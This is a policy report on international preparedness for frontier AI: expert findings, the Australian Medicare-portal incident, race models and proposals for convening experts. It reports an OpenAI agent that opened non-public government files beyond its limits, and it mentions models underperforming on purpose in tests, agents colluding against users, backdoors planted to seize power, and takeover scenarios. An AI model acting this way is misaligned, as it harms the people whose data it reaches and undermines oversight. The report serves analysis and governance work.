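| Geneva dialogue | A two-day discussion in July 2026 that included many countries new to the subject | Finding, before a wider audience |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | A non-binding statement by 32 states and the European Commission | Acceptance in principle |
| October scientists' letter | A request for isolation during tests, independent oversight and an incident register | Finding |
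| Paris Call | Non-binding promises by 18 leaders and 11 companies | Acceptance, with tasks divided between companies and governments |
| Bridgetown summit | Appeals for a risk management framework and for investment in poorer countries | Finding, with a request that states accept it |

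## Which gaps in preparedness for advanced AI have been found?

Expert bodies on AI have most consistently found that almost nobody outside AI companies can check what a frontier model can do. They agree much less about which other gaps matter.

Five reports published between 2024 and 2026 describe most of the gaps. Two come from UN bodies: the High-level Advisory Body on AI (September 2024) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026). The third, from May 2025, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that usually means AI able to do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person. A group led by Jerome Glenn, an American futurist, wrote it for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, whose members are former Assembly presidents. The fourth is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the researchers MacAskill and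 Moorhouse. The fifth, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), grew out of a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025, where about 80 people from government, industry and research spoke on condition that nobody would quote them by name.

### Checking what a model can do

The largest knowledge gap is about the models themselves. According to the UN panel, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. AI has no equivalent of the standard independent checks that medicines and aircraft must pass, so the panel writes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers hold back models they consider too dangerous, but no outsider verifies the thresholds they use.

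Independent testers would face several of the same difficulties as the companies. The answers to a test may have been in a model's training data. The best models now get nearly full marks on many tests, so those tests can't show which of two strong models is stronger. A model might also do badly on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities, either by its own choice or because someone told it to. That someone could be the developer, which is a good reason not to rely on the developer's own results. One promising method is to train a second program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the company gives them much deeper access.

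Tests of a single model also miss some risks from AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Several agents can interfere with one another or work together against the people using them. The panel wants testers to examine the whole system that people use, including its tools and surroundings.

Governments also know little about whether their rules work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, technical standards and industry alliances. Most apply within companies, and few include measures of their real-world effects. Some have no measurements, and others record only inputs. Pandemic planners had the same problem when they graded countries on their plans. Unmeasured rules may still work, and many AI rules are too new to judge, but ministers have little evidence for choosing among the instruments.

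Participants at the Federation of American Scientists forum similarly complained that a model's score on a law school entrance test is of little use to a security planner. They wanted governments to watch for specific abilities, such as automating a large part of research or working alone for long periods.

### Law for systems that act alone

The UN panel argues that institutions developed for software with a person in charge do not fit AI agents, because an agent can cause harm with no identifiable human involved. Rules on liability and incident reporting would have to establish who was in control of the agent.

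MacAskill and Moorhouse ask more specifically who pays for the harm an AI agent causes, whether anyone can trace an action to a particular agent and the person using it, and whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has crossed its border. A power to order a shutdown, which Britain has refused to create, would not answer any of these questions. A ministry could shut down the copy of an agent in its own country and still have no right to demand that another country hand over a copy running there.

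To address the gap, Glenn's group proposed a treaty, in the form of a UN framework convention on AGI, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. But governments would have to agree on what they were regulating, and speakers at the Capitol forum offered at least three definitions of AGI. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, and another as a "deception machine".

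### People to do the testing

According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Computing power is also unevenly spread. The United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.

If a small country relies on tests done elsewhere, those tests may not cover what its people need. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English. The panel says safeguards designed for other markets might miss, for example, a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. It also cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

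The panel suggests creating national and regional safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire technical staff, but it started with more money and closer ties to AI companies than most countries have. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists forum said that even the United States government lacks the capacity to respond well to more autonomous systems.

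### Countries and agencies left out

The High-level Advisory Body sorted its findings into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To show the representation gap, it looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The UN panel repeats the figure of 118 and attributes it to the UN's trade and development agency.

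The number measures membership, and some of the initiatives came from groups such as the G7 that most countries could not have joined. It does not show how well any country would cope in an emergency. Representation has since improved, at least formally, because the Geneva dialogue of July 2026 was open to every UN member.

There is less sign of progress on coordination. In 2024 the advisory body worried that separate efforts would produce incompatible rules. Two years later the panel still found no comparable standards for evaluating models and described the existing summits, standards bodies and networks as partial and ad hoc.

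Agencies within one government can be just as disconnected. The Federation of American Scientists describes American efforts as fragmented and suggests a central hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to bring together intelligence, planning and policy. It also proposes a secure channel through which companies could report incidents and worrying behaviour without fearing an unclear or punitive response. Companies might report more readily if they were less afraid of prosecution, but a government that promises leniency too freely gives up some of its power to punish carelessness.

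### Deciding when to act

By January 2026 the US government still had no robust contingency plans for future AI systems that create risks across society, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Participants at its forum wanted officials to work through scenarios such as loss of control or misuse by a terrorist group.

Everyday supervision of AI also lacks decision procedures. Many governments and companies promise human oversight, but the UN panel finds that nobody has turned this into a measurable requirement. Such a requirement would specify when a person must step in, whether they can still undo what the system has done, and who answers for the result. Putting a reviewer at every step does not automatically help, and the panel would rather use people where the situation is uncertain, depends heavily on context or calls for ethical judgement.

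The advisory body also found an implementation gap. Governments and companies had made many commitments on AI, but there was little to hold them to account if they did nothing.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

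Because this incident had little impact, it shows how companies and officials handle an AI incident when nothing forces them to hurry. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That was 83 days after the access, with both dates in Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day the emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament, which show how that time was spent.

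| Delay | Length | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, which existed by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Monitoring that would have caught the agent at the time |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | At least 29 days | A duty to report within a set time |
| From the email to the moment staff noticed it | Almost 36 hours | A channel that someone watched for urgent reports |
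| From the email to the day the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | Nine days | A rule on who else to tell |

The longest delay was in detection. The government's systems had not detected the agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

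Kwon said the second delay occurred because the company wanted more facts before it spoke to anyone. He also said its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wrote to their technical counterparts. They sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him saying that OpenAI had been trying to develop a standard for its own voluntary disclosures. A legal duty would have supplied a standard and might also have named a recipient, although OpenAI already had contacts in the government. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

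A reporting deadline normally starts when a company learns of an incident, so it would not have shortened the first 54 days. By October, OpenAI was monitoring its models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. Kwon said this had let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. No new law was in force by then. Monitoring probably explains most of the faster reporting, but after two weeks of bad headlines OpenAI also had a strong reason to report quickly.

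Once the agency that runs Medicare had opened the email, its security staff did fairly well. They began checking the report on Monday 14 September, confirmed the weakness the next day and took the portal offline that evening. But they rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. That was a fair description of the data, but it overlooked the fact that an AI agent had ignored the limits on what it could open. Other agencies might have needed to know this at once.

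Australia already had an office for that question, the AI Safety Institute, which had opened early in 2026. On 19 September an adviser to the minister asked the agency's head of security whether he had involved the institute, and he said no. The adviser suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". So Australia had no procedure for bringing in the expertise it already had.

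On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties. Legislation is due in 2027. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, similar to what the Federation of American Scientists suggested for the United States ten months earlier. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the 18 recommendations match what went wrong.

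The criminal law remains unclear. Officials will consider an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing harm. Head Topics says the agent broke no current law, but the police told the inquiry only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### What the UN panel may not examine

The General Assembly resolution that established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI limits the panel and the Geneva dialogue to "the non-military domain". The panel therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI, or the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns armed forces.

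Governments might not have created the panel without this limit. Scientists from the United States, China and Russia serve on it together, which would be much harder if it examined their countries' armed forces.

But the most capable models are useful to soldiers for the same reasons they are useful to companies. The panel can study how criminals use a model to break into computers, but not how a state's cyber forces use the same model. It can't ask whether defence ministries test their AI systems properly, or whom they would warn if one got out of control. An escaped military model could harm civilians just as much as an escaped commercial one. The UN's autonomous weapons talks cover only part of this gap, since they do not deal with AI that analyses intelligence or advises commanders.

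Unofficial groups have gone further. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists forum described two ways in which AI could lead to conflict. A state might take drastic steps to gain a lead in AI or deny one to a rival. Armed forces might also rely on AI in cyber operations and military decisions, leaving people less time to notice a mistake.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about what armies could do at home. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, but an automated army might never refuse. Someone inside the company that built it could also plant secret instructions and use them to seize power.

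Armed forces do not have to answer such questions, so a gap that could involve several nuclear powers gets less shared scientific study than the quality of chatbots in different languages.

### Which gaps matter most?

The disagreement stems partly from different expectations about the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may soon do much of the world's research. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that better efficiency lets the same computing power run about ten times as many equally capable systems each year. Together, these make AI research effort grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. They argue that if those trends last until AI does as much research as people do, a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade.

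Governments would not speed up to match AI-driven technological progress. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the problem with a version of the past century that runs ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take the risk of an AI takeover seriously, but their list of problems also includes new weapons, extreme concentration of power, values that a regime could make permanent, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and damage to people's ability to reason together. Many people who expect superhuman AI concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, because they think nothing else will matter if it fails. They also think that if alignment succeeds,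 superhuman AI can solve the remaining problems, a claim that MacAskill and Moorhouse reject.

They are willing to leave some of these problems for later, including very advanced nanotechnology, but give two main reasons for starting on others now. First, some problems will arrive before any AI capable of solving them. For example, a group could use moderately advanced AI to take over a country, and would then control the better AI that came later. Second, some opportunities will disappear. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one has won, it has no reason to share.

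The case depends heavily on the speed of change, which experts dispute. The UN panel reports that cautious forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1 per cent over ten years, while output rises about tenfold in one scenario of full automation. Under the cautious forecasts, governments have decades to settle questions such as who owns asteroids, and the panel's concerns about languages, child safety and technical staff look much more urgent. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about rapid change, a country that starts training evaluators now may not have them ready in time.

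Participants at the Federation of American Scientists forum tried to avoid the dispute by proposing "no-regrets" measures, such as planning and exercises, that would be worth having however fast AI advances. These measures are sensible, but they still need staff. Britain had accepted its pandemic lessons before it moved staff to Brexit work, and governments will again have to choose which work to staff.

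The sources also differ on whom governments should work with. The advisory body and the panel want every country involved. The Federation of American Scientists puts more weight on allies, especially those that supply chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a strong lead for one power, such as the United States and its allies, could let it slow down at the most dangerous moment. The countries that the advisory body counted as left out would probably see such a lead as part of the problem.

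### Do the lists only show what their authors care about?

There are good reasons to be suspicious of these findings. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, paid for the Federation of American Scientists report and was a partner in the forum. The report says that its views are not necessarily the institute's, but a funder can influence a report just by choosing its subject. Bodies working for the UN tend to conclude that the UN should do more. Yoshua Bengio belonged to Glenn's group and led the two main international assessments of AI, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected. Also, few governments had asked anyone to study the rights of digital minds.

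The best reply is that priorities affect which gaps people look for, but not whether a gap exists. People can check whether a country has a deadline for reporting AI incidents, whatever they believe about AGI. The Medicare case also provides evidence from outside this circle. OpenAI has different interests from the Future of Life Institute, but Kwon still told the Australian inquiry that his company would support mandatory disclosure. He may have had little choice, but his account of the delay fits the gap that the Federation of American Scientists had described in January.

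This supports the items on the lists more strongly than their order, which depends on forecasts and values. It also doesn't address gaps that nobody thought to look for. International experts could predict that reports of AI incidents would travel slowly, but they would have needed to know the agency's daily routine to predict that one would sit for a day and a half in an inbox meant for the public.

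## When should experts be convened on frontier AI?

Experts can look for gaps in one government's preparedness at almost any time. Agreements between rivals depend more on timing, because a country or company that expects to win has less reason to accept limits. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for limits on their own race. The US president refused, largely because he thought his country was ahead.

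### Why rivals find it harder to agree later

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree on rules more easily when they don't know how the rules will affect them. Suppose five companies are starting work on a new technology, and any of them might come first. They could all accept a rule that the leader must let the others inspect its work, since each is more likely to gain from the rule than to lose by it. Once one is clearly ahead, it will probably oppose the rule. Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, applied the argument to negotiations between countries in 1989.

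Competition in AI has made positions clearer and harder to give up. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its new shareholders will probably want it to keep its lead. Companies also have more to hide. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal but may make its work harder for outsiders to check.

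Governments also cite national security. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Later that month he said the race with China would have no second place, and explained why he did not want to cooperate much: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports the remark. Brennan and Buchanan would expect such a remark from someone who thinks he knows his position.

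The Oxford researcher Robert Trager sees the same attitude in both capitals. He writes in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of his *Foreign Affairs* article, that there is little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI.

Growing competition explains Trump's refusal better than it explains what the companies did. In 2023, no leading developer paused when the Future of Life Institute asked. Three years later, with far more money at stake, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. Young had also argued that a shock can help negotiators, and by then AI agents had carried out a series of hacks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the leaders wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals and feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The hacks and the motives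 Sacks described may both have played a part.

The best time to negotiate would be after the danger is clear but before anyone knows who will win, because doubt about the danger makes agreement harder and doubt about the winner makes it easier. That period may be short or may never come.

### Can experts share too much?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

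Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team then picks the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

The outcome depends on what the teams know. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of teams and *Δ* is the leader's lead in capability over the second team. The percentages come from applying the formulas to three examples. The first two have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, so the teams are hostile and skill matters a lot. The third has *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, so they are less hostile and cutting corners matters more.

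| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk, two hostile teams | Disaster risk, five hostile teams | Disaster risk, two less hostile teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ* / *en* | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | *Δ* / *e* | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities raises the danger because it gives teams reasons to cut corners. A team that learns it is weak drops precautions to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does so to stay in front. If two teams are fully hostile and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. In the third example, however, where enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, although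 they are still safest knowing nothing.

The model assumes that less safety always means more speed. A commenter in the online discussion *ai arms race* doubted this, since an AI system may need to be safe in some respects to work at all. But Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 set it back against competitors, which fits the assumption, at least for large precautions.

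A convening could therefore do harm if every developer explained how far it had progressed. Organisers could instead have developers share safety methods and accident reports with everyone, and give figures on their progress only to independent evaluators. The evaluators would tell the other developers only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. This separation would sometimes fail, because a detailed accident report can reveal what a model can do.

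Hiding progress would also achieve less among companies that already know roughly how far apart they are. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Rivals who agree to slow down need to see that the others are doing so. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and their formulas describe teams that have no agreement. It may be safer for developers to agree on limits and inspection first, and to exchange detailed figures afterwards.

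### How far AI moves while experts organise

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI began work in October 2023. The scientific panel it proposed first reported in July 2026, 33 months later. The panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can do. At seven months per doubling, the UN's 33 months contained about 4.7 doublings, and at four months they contained about 8.3:

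2^(33/7) ≈ 26 and 2^(33/4) ≈ 300.

By this measure, the tasks AI could complete became 26 to 300 times as long between the UN's first advisory group and its first scientific assessment. The advisory body published its final report in September 2024, so governments had UN advice for part of that time. Creating the panel and producing its first report took the remaining 22 months. By comparison, Bengio's team published its interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit, during which task length would have grown roughly two- to threefold.

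The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a horizon of ten hours therefore fails half of its ten-hour tasks, which is far too often for many uses. The tasks are mostly in software, so the figures are little guide to how models would perform in nursing or diplomacy. A model that can do tasks 26 times as long is also not necessarily 26 times as dangerous.

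In May 2026, METR also warned that its current tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached. The calculation is therefore partly an extrapolation, and the true factor could lie outside the range. But even by the low estimate, the panel was reporting on very different systems from those that existed when governments first asked for advice.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions with Treebeard, a tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The UN was slow partly because it included every member state. Governments could avoid part of the delay next time, because the panel now exists and can issue short briefs.

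### Now, at fixed intervals, or at a trigger

Governments can convene experts now without proof that a crisis is close, but the experts may study the wrong problem, as Britain's pandemic planners did when they prepared for influenza. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about the pause proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act as coherent agents or carry out significant cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He likens research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to stopping research on thin evidence, but it would not have applied to a meeting about who may order a data centre to shut down, because officials can answer that question without an advanced model.

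Meetings at fixed intervals keep people in contact, and nobody has to raise an alarm to convene them. But the interval is hard to choose. At the panel's doubling times, the tasks AI can do become three to eight times as long in a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties on advanced AI, including one for governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limits. Other researchers wanted revisions as often as every couple of months. Few ministers could keep meeting that often, although a small technical group might.

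Under a trigger system, governments meet after a specified event. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed base the trigger on the amount of computation used to train a model. This computation requires physical chips from a few suppliers, so outsiders can detect and measure it. But the proposed thresholds for closer oversight range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so more dangerous models will gradually fall below any fixed threshold.

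Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer stop some of its work whenever a model turns out to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that other developers who learn of the result stop related work too. But it is hard to say which results should count. A model that cannot answer biology questions is probably no help to someone making a weapon, but one that answers them well may not be much help either. Scholefield and colleagues report that one researcher suggested starting from evidence that would convince ministers, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be persuasive, but it would take time and need very careful safeguards.

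On 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested a more general measure called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Developers could calculate perplexity much faster than they could run a trial with volunteers, but it does not measure harm, and they would have to agree on the same test text and let someone check the results. OpenAI also published its progress on the measure, and in the race model this kind of disclosure may make rivals less careful.

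Governments can combine regular meetings with meetings called by a trigger. Regular technical meetings could keep the trigger up to date, and ministers could meet between them if it was met. No AI measure yet lets independent centres calculate the same risk, as they can for an asteroid, so people would still have to judge when the trigger had been met.

### MacAskill's convention

William MacAskill, who co-wrote "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", has sketched a plan for such a judgement. He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological development, including that of AI itself. He called the plan work in progress and did not intend to pursue it further, but it is unusually specific about timing.

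Governments would first define a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using technical tests, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines. MacAskill wants the threshold to be early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of takeover and no country is far stronger than all the others. A country that had fallen behind could then still pressure the leader, for example by withholding essential equipment. He also wants it late enough that politicians can see the explosion coming and AI systems can help them deliberate.

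The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel declared the threshold crossed. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights or take similar hostile action. MacAskill expects that the United States would still make the main decisions, as it largely did when countries drafted the UN Charter.

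The treaties would cover subjects that have little or no regulation:

- limits on further AI development, spending on safety, and who may have the most powerful systems;
- new weapons and technologies for persuasion or surveillance;
- newly valuable resources on Earth and in space;
- how to protect democracy and people's economic power once machines can do all human work, including that of soldiers and police;
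- the rights of digital beings;
- problems that nobody has thought of yet.

A month is very short for this list. WHO's members have spent about a year and a half on one annex about sharing pathogens. MacAskill responds that setting a date with a known purpose would encourage people to prepare drafts beforehand, as they often do before a constitutional convention. Delegates could also extend the convention.

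The most obvious objection is that a country in the lead will not want to pause. MacAskill replies that a pause would make theft, interrupted chip supplies or a pre-emptive attack less likely, and that the intelligence explosion might threaten the leaders' own hold on power. Trump's remarks in 2026 count against this, since he saw no reason to act while his country was ahead. But they don't settle the matter, because he also called the danger a hoax, and the plan assumes that leaders believe it is real.

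MacAskill concedes that a month's pause might be too long if the leader were only a few months ahead. His only reply is that he expects the lead to be more than one month. Because the pause would cover all American companies, the country's lead over China matters more than the gap between those companies, which Amodei puts at only a few months. Outsiders know much less about the lead over China.

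The agreements might also have little effect if the United States soon became powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill suggests that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could require further development to happen within an international project. The second answer is better because it would change who controlled the technology, but it would also require a much larger concession from the United States than a month's pause.

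Another weakness is that the convention would start too late if AI improved drastically within days or weeks, and would be unnecessary if AI improved slowly enough for ordinary politics to cope. MacAskill thinks a change over months or a few years is most likely, and that an unnecessary convention would do little harm. He thinks the best alternative is to regulate each problem as soon as possible. He would accept some delay in exchange for better knowledge and help from AI, though he also expects that planning a convention would lead to more early regulation.

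These replies do not resolve one reader's concern that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed some tests, even though progress was not exploding. A false alarm would make the next declaration harder to believe. Or the explosion might never come, while governments waited for it and neglected dangers that built up gradually. The reader also thought some countries might promise a great deal because they never expected to have to deliver it.

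A panel would have faced this problem in September 2026, had one existed. Amodei wrote then that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he was right, AI may already have been close to MacAskill's threshold. But Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the risks as overblown. The experts would have had to choose between such claims while the companies held much of the evidence.

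### Has the early moment passed?

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies called for preparations in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development across the industry, but does not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, write that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said the statement would help people know that others also saw a possible need to coordinate. Under the race model, that kind of information should be much safer to share than news of a rival's progress.

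Amodei went further on 12 September. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, but gave no calculation for this estimate. Trump responded that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

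The companies have since taken some steps without him. Business Standard reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller research projects. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving its successors until 14 days after training. The postponement shows that a developer can accept a delay longer than MacAskill's month.

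They also show how much competition limits what a company will do alone. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic itself encourages others to race by trying to lead.

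The early opportunity for a binding agreement between the United States and China on the pace of AI seems to have passed, at least while the American president is confident of winning. As a more realistic step, Trager proposes an international body to set AI standards, modelled partly on the boards that govern global finance. Despite Trump's reluctance to cooperate more, the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, a narrow agreement that requires neither side to give up a lead.

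American companies are in a different position. If they are only a few months apart, none can be sure of staying ahead, so they still have the uncertainty that Brennan and Buchanan thought made agreement easier. But they lack legal permission to coordinate and a way to bind developers who refuse. Congress could provide both. The Democrats' victories in the November elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. Some members of Congress want much more than Amodei does. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place.

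Governments therefore have good reason to convene experts now on incident reporting, shared tests and emergency powers, and to have them draft stronger agreements in case politics changes, as the seismologists did. They should also decide soon who would judge whether AI had crossed a threshold, because once it is clear that a ruling would end one company's or country's lead, that party will want to choose the judges.

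## Who should convene the experts, and who should take part?

Governments that want experts to meet on frontier AI may still disagree about who should convene them, because the convener usually picks the experts and sets their question. No existing convener is at once quick, well informed, widely accepted and independent, so the choice depends on the meeting's purpose.

### Six possible conveners

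The entries in this table are judgements, based on how these bodies or others like them have performed so far.

| Convener | Speed | Access to non-public information | Acceptance by states | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Slow to set up a body, faster once it exists | Weak, since companies and governments choose what to share | Widest | Fairly good, though governments set the mandate |
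| Group of willing states | Fast | Fair, if the developers' home governments join | Good among members, uncertain elsewhere | Depends on who controls the text |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Fast | Best, through testing agreements with developers | Weak outside a small, mostly rich group | Mixed, since governments fund the institutes and developers grant the access |
| Science academies | Moderate | Weak | Broad respect, but no commitment to act | Strong |
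| United States and China alone | Fast when both leaders want it | Potentially very good, but each side has reasons to hold back | Strong between the two, doubtful elsewhere | Weak |
| Private organisers | Fastest | Varies, though people may speak more frankly | No government has to respond | Free of governments, but dependent on funders |

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which followed a workshop in July 2024, compares three possible hosts for a yearly report on advanced AI. It rates the network of safety institutes as able to keep working through political and commercial disputes, but weak on global inclusiveness. It rates the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, as strong on competence and mixed on everything else. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, does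 best on independence and inclusiveness, but it often raises money project by project and might have less influence over companies than a body with government backing.

Since then the institutes have gained access to more models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that in May 2026 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But in June President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the institute's tests would be part of the arrangement. The network may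 be less robust than it looked in 2024 if one order can push aside its best-informed institute.

A group of willing states working through their institutes still looks like the best choice for finding gaps in preparedness. It can start within months, and each member can fix the gaps it finds at home without waiting for the others. The group would be a poor choice for writing rules for every country to follow, because most countries would have had no part in writing them.

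### A broad assessment and a narrow one

Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could meet every demand for a scientific assessment of AI. A report that covers more subjects can win over countries that care more about AI's benefits than its dangers, but it takes longer and gives governments more to dispute. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects a report's rigour but leaves out the newest results, many of which only companies have.

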